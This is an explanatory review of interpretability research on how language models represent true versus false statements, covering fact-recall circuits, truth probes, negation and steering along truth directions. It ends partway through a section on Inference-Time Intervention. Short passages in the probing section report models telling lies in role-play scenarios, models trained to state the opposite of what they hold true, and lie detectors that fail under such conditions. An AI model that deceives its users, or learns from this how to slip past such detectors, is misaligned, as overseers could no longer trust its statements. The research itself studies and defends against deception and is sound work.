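# How language models separate true from counterfactual statements: what interpretability studies have found

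## What a "truth circuit" is claimed to be

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. During training on an enormous amount of writing, it stores many facts. For example, a typical model continues "iPhone was developed by" with "Apple". Training text and users' prompts also contain falsehoods. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the computations inside a network as well as its outputs, have tried to find out what a model does with a false sentence.

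"Truth circuit" is a loose name for what some of them seem to have found, namely a part of the network that tells true from false. The findings behind the name are not all of one kind. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a region of a model's internal space where "2 + 2 = 4" and "The capital city of France is Rome" land on opposite sides of a single dividing plane. *Truth Neurons* (2025) reports that suppressing certain neurons makes a model less accurate on tests of truthfulness. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, followed a contest instead, between a stored fact and a false claim in the prompt. Their prompts look like this:

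> Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by

"Apple" is the answer from training, and "Google" is the answer from the prompt. The term "truth circuit" is used both for the mechanism that determines which answer the model gives and for the mechanism that represents the first sentence as false, although these are separate matters.

### From a prompt to the next word

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its only task is to assign a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Ortu and colleagues did most of their work on GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, including "Apple" and "Google".

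Each token of the prompt starts out as a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, and passes through a stack of 12 layers. A layer does not overwrite the vector. It adds to it:

$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here $x^l$ is the vector at one token position after layer $l$, and $a^l$ and $m^l$ are the outputs of the layer's attention and feed-forward parts. Researchers call the running total $x^l$ the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token an activation. Because the total is a sum, they can measure how much each component contributed to it.

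Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads. At each position, a head computes weights for the tokens up to that point, then uses those weights to mix transformed copies of their vectors into the current position. At the final "by", a head might put most of its weight on "Google". The feed-forward layer (often called an "MLP", for multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back.

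After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the logits into probabilities. Whether "Apple" or "Google" ranks higher depends only on which has the larger logit.

A circuit is a set of parts in a model that are claimed to do a particular job. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines it as a subgraph of the model's computation. The nodes are components such as attention heads and feed-forward layers, and the edges are the flows of information between them. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns. In an illustration from *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, and the circuit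 leads the model to predict "Sally".

The mechanism uses two attention heads. The earlier head writes information about each token into the position after it, so the vector at "Google" contains information about "by". At the second "by", the later head, called the induction head, matches that information, attends to "Google" and raises its logit. Barez and colleagues note that this pair is enough to produce the behaviour in a two-layer attention-only network, while larger models have more complicated versions. The mechanism does not depend on facts about who makes phones, so it would raise the logit of "Google" just as much if the sentence were true.

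### How a model recalls a fact

The push towards "Apple" has another origin, and the standard account of it comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues' *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, prompts like "The Space Needle is in downtown". They ran the model normally, then again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one internal state to its value from the normal run, to see which restorations made the right answer likely again.

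Across 1,000 facts, Meng and colleagues found a strong effect at the end of the prompt, as expected, and another in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring a single state in those middle layers recovered up to 8.7 points. When they restored only the feed-forward outputs at that token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They proposed that the middle feed-forward layers look up properties of the subject and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last position.

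To test the proposal, they changed the weights of one feed-forward layer to rewrite individual facts, for example so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris. To score these edits, they needed false facts to which the model did not already assign a high probability, so they built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records. Each record pairs a true fact with a false alternative and adds paraphrases and questions about neighbouring subjects. On GPT-2 XL, the edit made the false answer more probable than the true one in effectively every test case and in 96.4% of paraphrases. CounterFact is now often used in work on false statements. Ortu and colleagues drew their 10,000 test prompts from it, keeping only cases where each answer is a single token and the model completes the fact correctly when no false sentence precedes it.

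Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, turned this into a sequence of three steps, using GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Transferred to the iPhone prompt, it would go like this:

1. Early feed-forward layers enrich the vector at "iPhone" with many things associated with the iPhone.
2. The relation, "was developed by", reaches the last position.
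3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to pull the matching attribute, "Apple", out of the enriched subject vector.

Geva and colleagues got most of their evidence by blocking parts of the computation. Cancelling the early feed-forward layers removed about 88% of the subject-related words that they could read from the subject's vector, while cancelling attention removed less than 30%. Stopping the last position from attending to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. They also found that attention heads can store facts as well as move information. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found a head whose own weights held the link from subject to attribute.

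The general outline has held up better than the specific locations. As Geva and colleagues noted, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) showed that editing weights outside the location identified by tracing can still change a fact. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing on GPT-2 XL but swapped the subject for a similar one instead of adding noise. The feed-forward peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swaps, and Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise partly disrupts the model's normal workings.

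A third correction concerns other model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models fitted the 2022 picture, but in models built on Qwen the earliest attention layers contributed more than the feed-forward layers. Restoring those attention layers had a large effect, but cutting them out of the path hardly mattered. Choe and colleagues settled on attention only after they judged the cutting method too weak and replaced it with a harsher one. The four models they present in most detail have 1.5 billion parameters or fewer. Still, it is no longer safe to assume that facts sit in the feed-forward layers of a model nobody has checked.

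### Two questions under one name

On the iPhone prompt, a copying mechanism favours "Google" and a recall mechanism favours "Apple". Knowing which answer the model outputs doesn't settle whether it represents "iPhone was developed by Google" as false anywhere, or vice versa.

GPT-2 small completes 96% of such prompts with "Google". A model that does this may have failed to detect the falsehood. Or its activations at the first full stop may clearly mark the sentence as false, but it continues the pattern anyway, which is reasonable after the word "Redefine". *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) starts from the observation that models sometimes generate false statements despite apparently encoding that they are false.

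The model can also output "Apple" without judging the first sentence. If recall at the second "iPhone" is strong enough, "Apple" gets the higher logit, and no component has to compare the earlier sentence with memory.

A small change to the prompt can distinguish competition between copying and recall from a representation of truth. If "Apple" replaces "Google" in the first sentence, copying and recall give the same answer and no longer compete. A representation of truth, if the model has one, should still respond, because the first sentence has changed from false to true. If the sentence is about an invented gadget, the model can copy the answer but has no fact to recall, so its output provides no evidence about truth.

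The two could be connected. In the small models that *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* studies, the separation of true from false contexts appears after the fact-lookup circuit has formed, and the models use this separation to adjust their confidence in the attribute they predict. But neither finding implies such a connection, so it has to be demonstrated in each model.

### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

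The word "counterfactual" causes a similar muddle, because the literature uses it for three different things.

In CounterFact and the work that builds on it, a counterfactual is a false statement, such as "iPhone was developed by Google." In the iPhone prompt, "Google" is the counterfactual token and "Apple" is the factual token.

Philosophers and linguists usually use "counterfactual" to mean a conditional about a supposed world, such as "If Google had developed the iPhone, it would run Android." Accepting that sentence doesn't mean believing that Google developed the iPhone. The sentence can be true even though both halves are false on their own, so a detector of false statements might well misclassify it.

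In experiments on model internals, a counterfactual is often an altered input that a researcher runs for comparison. Zhang and Nanda pair "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in". Neither prompt contains a falsehood. They use the second only to get the model's activations for a different subject.

### What each method can establish

That pair of prompts is also the standard illustration of *activation patching*, of which the 2022 noise experiment was an early form. A researcher records activations on the Eiffel Tower prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one component's activation replaced by the recorded one. If the output moves from "Rome" to "Paris", that component carries information the model uses, and restoring it is sufficient, in this setting, to bring the answer back. Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the move by the logit difference, $LD$ = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome"),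 scaled so that 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery:

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{altered}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{altered}}}$$

They prefer it to the plain probability of "Paris" because probability can overlook components that push against the right answer.

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average value. If the behaviour disappears, the component was necessary for it, but a component may still contribute to a behaviour that survives, because networks often have redundant routes to the same output. The suppression experiment in *Truth Neurons* gives evidence of necessity. Showing that a component is tied to truth in particular also requires that suppressing it leave unrelated abilities intact, which Barez and colleagues list as a separate requirement called specificity.

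*Scaling* amplifies a component instead of switching it off. Ortu and colleagues multiplied a few chosen attention weights by a constant. If the output changes, the component can steer the answer, which is useful for controlling the model, but it may matter much less at its normal strength.

A whole circuit should be both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. It is sufficient if the behaviour persists when activations from an altered input replace everything outside the circuit. Barez and colleagues write that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that they typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

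Two further methods read the network's internal state without changing it. One of them, the *logit lens*, takes a vector from the middle of the network and converts it to logits as though it were the final one, showing which tokens would score highest at that point. The results may be unreliable in early layers, which may encode information in a form that this conversion distorts. Even a clear result shows only that information can be recovered from the vector, not that later layers use it.

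*Probing* trains a simple classifier on activations from labelled examples, such as true and false sentences, and tests it on new ones. High accuracy shows that the label can be read from the activations, but it does not show whether the model uses this information or exactly what the probe has learned. Barez and colleagues advise training a second probe on randomly assigned labels to see how much of the accuracy comes from the classifier's own flexibility. That control does not catch a probe that has learned some other property that correlates with truth in its training sentences, a concern that *The Geometry of Truth* raises about earlier truth probes.

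## Probing studies of true and false statements

A truth probe built in the usual way can easily learn something that merely correlates with truth. Since 2023, researchers have learned most about these probes by testing them on sentences unlike those they were trained on.

### Building a truth probe

Probing studies start with short sentences labeled true or false, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India" (true) and "Indium has the symbol As" (false). The model processes the sentences one at a time, and the researcher saves one activation for each. This is usually the activation at the last token, because attention only carries information forward and no earlier position can reflect the whole claim.

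Ending statements with a full stop can affect a probe's results. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, compared statements with and without one. "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." end in the same token, so their activations at that token don't differ until the model has moved information there from "star" or "planet". Without the full stop, the final activations come from two different words. Vicidomini measured the difference with AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Before the first layer, AUROC should be 0.5, since the model has not computed anything yet. Without the full stop it averaged 0.534 across six models, so the words alone slightly predicted whether a statement was true.

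The researcher also has to pick a layer. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) looked for the layer where the activations for true and false statements are furthest apart relative to the scatter within each group. In the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 model, this was layer 12. Each activation $a$ there is a list of 4,096 numbers.

A linear probe multiplies those numbers by a list of weights $w$ and adds them up. In logistic regression, the sum becomes a probability:

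$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a+b)}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and the offset $b$ to fit the labels $y_i$ (1 for true, 0 for false) by minimising

$$-\sum_i \left[\,y_i\log P_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-P_i)\,\right]$$

The simpler alternative takes the average activation of each class and subtracts:

$$w=\bar a_{\text{true}}-\bar a_{\text{false}}$$

*The Geometry of Truth* introduced "mass-mean probing", which uses the difference $w$ between a model's average activations on true and false statements as a candidate truth direction. The probe classifies a new sentence as true if its activation along $w$ lies on the true side of the midpoint between the two averages.

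With thousands of weights and perhaps a few hundred sentences, a probe can fit almost any labelling, so only its accuracy on unseen sentences is informative. Choosing the best-scoring layer can also make a probe look better than it is. Vicidomini tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B by randomly swapping the true and false labels within pairs and repeating the whole search over layers 200 times. The best layer's AUROC averaged 0.588 with the shuffled labels, above the chance level of 0.5, compared with 0.938 with the real labels. A stricter test holds out a whole topic, so that a probe trained on cities and animals has to classify sentences about chemical elements.

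### Early results with labelled sentences

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used this stricter test in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They assembled 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, elements, scientific facts and inventions. Their probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers instead of a single weighted sum. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they applied the probe to five layers each of OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, training it on five topics and testing it on the sixth.

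Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that the approach also worked on a larger model, a LLaMA with 33 billion parameters. Their probes correctly classified 69% to 88% of statements on the six original topics, depending on topic and layer. These figures are somewhat inflated because Levinstein and Herrmann kept the best of ten probes each time. Still, a probe trained without any sentences about companies could separate true statements about companies from false ones well above chance.

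A probe that separates true from false sentences may be detecting something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe learns to predict the label, and that researchers can only label sentences on which people already agree. Many properties nearly coincide with truth in such sentences, so a probe that responded to "commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online" would have scored just as well.

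### Probing without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already tried to do without labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a yes-no question cannot have both answers. They write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and save the activation for each version. From every "Yes" activation they subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations, and likewise for "No", so that the probe cannot simply read off the last word. The probe then assigns each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No", and training minimises the average over all questions of

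$$\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The left-hand term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the other term, the confidence loss, penalises uncertain answers. Two probabilities of 0.5 give a total loss of 0 + 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04. Probabilities of 1 and 0 give a loss of zero, but so do 0 and 1, so the loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both readings and kept the better one, so accuracy cannot fall below 50%.

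"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six models on ten datasets, which included movie-review sentiment, story completion and questions about a passage. On average, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% when the models answered directly and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. These averages exclude T0, which had been trained on most of the datasets. On GPT-J, the only GPT-style model tested, CCS's accuracy was 61.7%.

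Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt didn't affect most of the models, but UnifiedQA's own answers dropped from 80.4% to 70.9% correct. The accuracy of CCS on UnifiedQA's activations stayed about the same (82.1% before, 83.8% after). So in that model, information about the right answer remained readable when the output was wrong.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss is not specific to knowledge. For any yes-or-no property $h$ of a question, such as whether it contains the letter "k", a probe can output $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$. These add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is also zero. A probe for the letter "k" therefore has the same loss as a perfect truth probe.

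The proof doesn't establish whether a real probe would learn such a property, since a linear probe can find only what is easy to read from the activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments. In the clearest one, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each movie-review prompt given to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The CCS probes' accuracy on sentiment fell to chance. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

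In a more natural version, the prompt said that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. That prompt also described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, which arguably makes her opinion relevant. In an instruction-tuned model, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion emphatically. Plots of Chinchilla's activations showed clusters for Alice's opinion with smaller clusters for the actual sentiment inside them, so the correct answer was also present, but less prominent.

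Levinstein and Herrmann found the same problem without planting anything. They trained CCS on plain factual sentences and their negations, and accuracy stayed between 50% and 57% even though the loss was low. In the last layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, although about half of each group were true. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", which the subtraction step should have hidden. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the general pattern, in which subtracting the averages removes the most salient difference between the two versions and CCS then finds the next most salient one, which may not be knowledge.

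### Negated sentences

Training on labels avoids the ambiguity of the CCS loss, but supervised probes are also unreliable on negated sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann trained their LLaMA probes almost entirely on affirmative sentences, then tested them on sentences like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes were right on only 37% to 41% of negated scientific facts and 43% to 56% of negated statements about companies.

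A score well under 50% is more informative than a score of 50% because it means the probe still responds to something systematic, but often with the sign reversed. Adding the affirmative versions of the test sentences and negated sentences from the other topic to the training data raised accuracy only to 53–63%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably not found a representation of truth.

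Bürger and colleagues gave a more hopeful explanation. They proposed that two directions are involved, and that an activation is approximately

$$a=\mu+\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation for the topic, $\tau$ is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and $p$ (for polarity) is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ does so only in affirmative sentences and points the other way in negated ones. Bürger and colleagues estimated both by least squares, choosing the two vectors that reproduce the measured activations with the smallest total squared error.

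A two-dimensional example shows how a probe goes wrong. Let $\mu$ be zero, $t_G=(1,0)$ and $t_P=(0,2)$. For affirmative sentences, true activations are at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2), so a difference-of-means probe trained only on these sentences points along (1, 2).

| Sentence | $\tau$ | $p$ | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal is in India. | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | +5 | +1 |
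| Bhopal is in Peru. | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Bhopal is not in Peru. | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | +1 |
| Bhopal is not in India. | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | +3 | −1 |

The affirmative probe classifies both affirmative sentences correctly but gets both negated ones wrong. A true negated sentence scores $(t_G+t_P)\cdot(t_G-t_P)=|t_G|^2-|t_P|^2$, which is 1 − 4 = −3 here. The probe therefore misclassifies negated sentences when $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$. If $t_P$ were (0, 0.5), it would classify all four sentences correctly. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences makes the $t_P$ parts cancel and leaves a probe along (1, 0), which classifies all four correctly.

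The product $\tau p$ is +1 if the statement would be true without the "not", and −1 if it would be false. It is therefore +1 for both "Bhopal is in India" and "Bhopal is not in India", and −1 for both sentences about Peru. More loosely, it indicates whether Bhopal and the country belong together. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can't distinguish this association from truth, because the two always match in its training data.

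Bürger and colleagues tested the idea on statements about six topics, in affirmative and negated form and joined by "and" or "or". Including two more varied collections used only for testing, they had about 45,000 statements. They worked mainly with the instruction-tuned LLaMA3-8B and found the same structure in its base version, in Gemma-7B and in LLaMA2-13B. The final version of *Truth is Universal* adds Mistral-7B. They also built a classifier called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), which uses an activation's position along $t_G$ and corrects for whether the sentence is negated. These are the accuracies of TTPD and two older methods on the instruction-tuned LLaMA3-8B:

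| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen topics, affirmative and negated | 93.9% | 94.5% | 82.3% |
| Sentences with "and" or "or" | 75.1% | 70.2% | 69.7% |
| Lies in role-play scenarios | 95% | 79% | 73% |

On unseen topics, ordinary logistic regression does just as well once its training data contain enough negated sentences, so better training data was most of the solution to the negation problem. Levinstein and Herrmann probably gained so little from adding negations because they had only 550 among some 16,000 affirmative statements and read the last few layers of the network instead of an earlier one. Bürger and colleagues used equal numbers of negated and affirmative statements.

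TTPD's advantage shows up on the lies, in a small test of 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. LLaMA3-8B produced these in scenarios such as selling a house with termites, and the first author sorted them by hand. Later tests of probes on other kinds of falsehood have been discouraging. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found that many of eight earlier probes fail when a model plays a character with false beliefs. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that activation-based detectors did much worse on models trained to state the opposite of what they hold true.

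The two-direction account has held up better. Vicidomini repeated the negation test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model from a different family. A direction fitted to affirmative sentences reached an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative sentences and 0.079 on negated ones, close to a perfect reversal. The general direction $t_G$ reached 0.954 on the negated sentences. By the formula above, a reversal that strong requires $t_P$ to be longer than $t_G$, so in this model the association between the two names affects the activations more than the truth of the sentence does.

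Vicidomini also looked for the dominant direction in true-false pairs of both polarities, without using labels for which sentences were negated. This direction was almost identical to $t_P$ (a cosine similarity of 0.959, where 1 means the same direction) but had little in common with $t_G$ (0.157). Farquhar and colleagues' objection that an unsupervised search finds whatever is most prominent applies here too, since the most prominent feature was the association that $t_P$ captures.

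### Unknown facts and sentences with no truth value

Every probe so far sorts sentences into two classes using labels that reflect what people know, but a model may not have learned all of those facts. Vicidomini gave Qwen2.5-1.5B 200 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of true facts paired with false alternatives, and the model completed only 32% of them correctly. A single truth direction reached an AUROC of 0.792 on CounterFact sentences, against 0.938 on 45 pairs of common facts such as capitals and chemical symbols. The most obvious explanation is that the model has not learned many of the CounterFact facts, although the CounterFact sentences are also more varied. Vicidomini also argues that a single direction captures more of the available signal, relative to a full linear probe, in models that know more. Results from 14 small models support this only loosely. The two Llama 3.2 models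 follow the pattern, but the two Granite and two Gemma models go slightly or clearly the other way.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) addresses statements that a model knows too little about to judge. The paper defines a statement as true for a model if the model's stored knowledge gives it enough support, false if the knowledge gives its negation enough support, and neither if both lack enough support. A probe with one score and one threshold can't represent the third case, because it treats the probability of a statement as one minus the probability of its negation and so has to classify every statement as true or false.

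The researchers invented names to create statements that no model could have any information about, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They mixed these with true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, in affirmative and negated form, and tested 16 open models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. They also let the two-class probes abstain by counting a statement as "neither" whenever a probe did not assign it to exactly one of "true" and "false". The probes, including TTPD, still often confidently classified statements about the invented cities as true or false.

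The sAwMIL method trains three probes, each of which separates one class of statement from the other two: true, false, and neither. It also examines all the tokens and learns which ones carry the signal, rather than assuming that the last token is the best place to look. It classified the statements better than the two-class probes and generalized better across datasets.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the "true" and "false" probes point in nearly independent directions. They measured this with an effective rank, which is 1 if both probes lie on a single line and 2 if they are fully independent, and found 1.93. If statements about invented cities simply lay halfway between the true and the false ones, the probes would point in nearly opposite directions. The second dimension here has to do with missing knowledge, whereas Bürger and colleagues needed one to handle the word "not".

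It is less clear what the "neither" probe responds to. A model may well register that names like "Staakess" and "Marbate" are unfamiliar without representing anything about the truth of the sentence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented names are a stand-in and need further validation. As a next step, they suggest using real facts from after a model's training, which would be a better test because the names could all be familiar.

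A sentence can also be hard to classify even when every word in it is familiar. Suppose A says that B is telling the truth, B says that C is lying, and C says that A is lying and B is telling the truth. Each person's truthfulness depends on someone else's, so none can be settled first, but checking all eight combinations shows that only one works: A and B are truthful and C is not. In *Phantom Paradoxes*, Bae (2026) gave four open models 56 circular puzzles of this kind, each with a single solution, and asked about one of the statements. Bae also made a version of each puzzle that had the same solution but replaced enough of the references with plain facts to break the circle. On average, the models wrongly called the circular puzzles contradictory 31 percentage points more often than the non-circular versions.

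Bae then read the models' activations along truth directions fitted to simple arithmetic statements, such as the false claim that 35 and 34 add up to 70. The activation at the end of the question leaned towards the correct answer in the twins, but the reading was no better than chance in the circular puzzles. Two other results count against the explanation that the models call a puzzle contradictory because they fail to work out the truth value. When the same puzzles appeared as logical formulas with no mention of truth, the probe again failed to recover the answer, yet the models called them contradictory much less often. Among the twins, the probe worked mainly where one step of reasoning settled the answer, but the 31-point gap in behaviour was the same for puzzles that needed several steps.

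If a direction fitted to sums separates true from false statements only at chance level on logic puzzles, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent truth when it solves them. The model may encode truth there in a different way, which the direction doesn't detect.

### Reading a signal and using it

Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions from Harding for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern to do its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Probe accuracy is evidence about whether the pattern carries the information, but not about whether the model uses the pattern.

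Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. Someone who reverses each tip makes excellent forecasts based entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle invests according to his original tips, so the forecasts are not his beliefs. A truth probe is like the person reversing the tips. It is trained to label statements accurately, while the model was trained to predict the next word, so the combination of activation values the probe uses need not play any part in the model's predictions. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to change the activation along the probe's direction and see whether the model's output changes.

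## Interventions on the truth signal

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark first identified which activations to change in the LLaMA-2 models. Adding a truth direction to those activations led the models to label false statements "TRUE", and subtracting it led them to label true statements "FALSE".

### Steering answers about truth

Marks and Tegmark wrote simple statements that the models almost certainly understand, about which countries cities are in, what Spanish words mean and how numbers compare. They also negated these statements, joined pairs of them with "and" or "or", and added messier collections from earlier work, including CounterFact.

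A model trained to predict text might separate probable sentences from improbable ones without representing truth. A control dataset tests for this with 10,000 nonfactual passages that end in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. Negated sentences also help distinguish truth from probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it would make the sentence false. For this model, truth and probability correlate at 0.85 for plain city statements and at −0.63 for negated ones.

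To find the relevant activations, they gave the models two statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago" and saved the activations. Then they reran the Chicago prompt many times, each time replacing one activation with its Toronto counterpart, and measured how far "TRUE" gained on "FALSE". In the 13-billion-parameter model, three groups of activations had an effect:

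- The activations at the city's name probably represent Chicago or Toronto itself.
- Those at the end of the statement, on its last token and the full stop, come after the whole claim.
- Those at the end of the prompt already contain the answer. Converting them directly to logits puts tokens like "TRUE" at the top.

The end-of-statement group is the candidate for a truth signal. Both prompts have the same tokens there, so the difference must have come from the city's name through attention. Patching alone can't rule out that this difference represents the city's identity rather than whether the statement is true. The location also varies, since the 70-billion-parameter model gathered this information at the full stop for city statements but not for Spanish translations.

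Marks and Tegmark then trained probes on these activations. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. Probes trained on the likely and unlikely passages also did well on the translations, where truth and probability nearly coincide, but they did worse than chance on datasets where the two differ. A representation of plausibility therefore can't explain the number probes' success.

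For the steering test, they used new prompts about Spanish words. They scaled each probe's direction so that, by the probe's own measure, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. They added it to the end-of-statement activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. With $D$ as the average of P("TRUE") − P("FALSE"), the effect on false statements is

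$$\frac{D_{\text{false, steered}}-D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}}-D_{\text{false}}}$$

A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. The formula for the opposite change is analogous.

| Direction fitted to | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
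| Cities, plain and negated | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, plain only | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Intervening along a direction learned from geography almost completely reversed the 13-billion-parameter model's answers about Spanish vocabulary. This is good evidence that the model uses something general along that direction when prompted to judge whether a statement is true.

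The direction in the bottom row, fitted to nonfactual text, also had a large effect even though its probe detects truth poorly, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why. One likely reason is that all the test statements were plain translations, for which truth and probability correlate at 0.95, so making a sentence seem plausible has much the same effect as making it seem true. The effect of the direction fitted to plain and negated statements about cities is harder to explain this way, because plausibility and word association largely cancel out in its training data. Steering negated statements would have been a more direct test.

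### Why a good probe can be a poor lever

The logistic regression probes classified the Spanish statements about as accurately as the difference-of-means probes, yet they had much less effect on the 13-billion-parameter model.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is the sum of +1 for a true statement or −1 for a false one, some noise, and an amount $u$ that reflects an unrelated property such as formality. The second is $u$. The best classifier subtracts the second number from the first, which removes the effect of formality, so its direction is (1, −1). The difference of means is (2, 0), because formality is the same on average in both classes.

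Suppose an intervention aims to move the average false statement, at (−1, 0), to the average true one, at (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) moves it to (0, −1). The probe's score is now 0 − (−1) = 1, the same as for the average true statement, but the truth coordinate has moved only half the distance and the formality coordinate has changed as well. Adding (2, 0) instead moves the false statement exactly to (1, 0).

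Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the whole range between these two kinds of direction:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means, $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. With a small $\lambda$, the direction corrects for unrelated variation, as the subtraction does in the example, while a large $\lambda$ brings it close to $\Delta\mu$.

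A direction can appear to steer well simply because it disrupts the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore adjusted the strength of each intervention until all of them changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three instruction-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best probe was not the best steering direction, and directions closer to the difference of means steered better. This pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

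If intervening along a logistic probe's direction doesn't change a model's answers, that is weak evidence that the model ignores the property the probe was trained to detect, because a better-chosen direction may still change them.

### Changing how truthfully a model answers

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) went beyond labelling sentences "TRUE" and tried to improve a model's ordinary answers to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of about 800 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. They trained a separate probe on the output of each attention head, and the best probe reached 83.3% accuracy. They then chose 48 heads and shifted their outputs in the truthful direction while the model wrote its answer.

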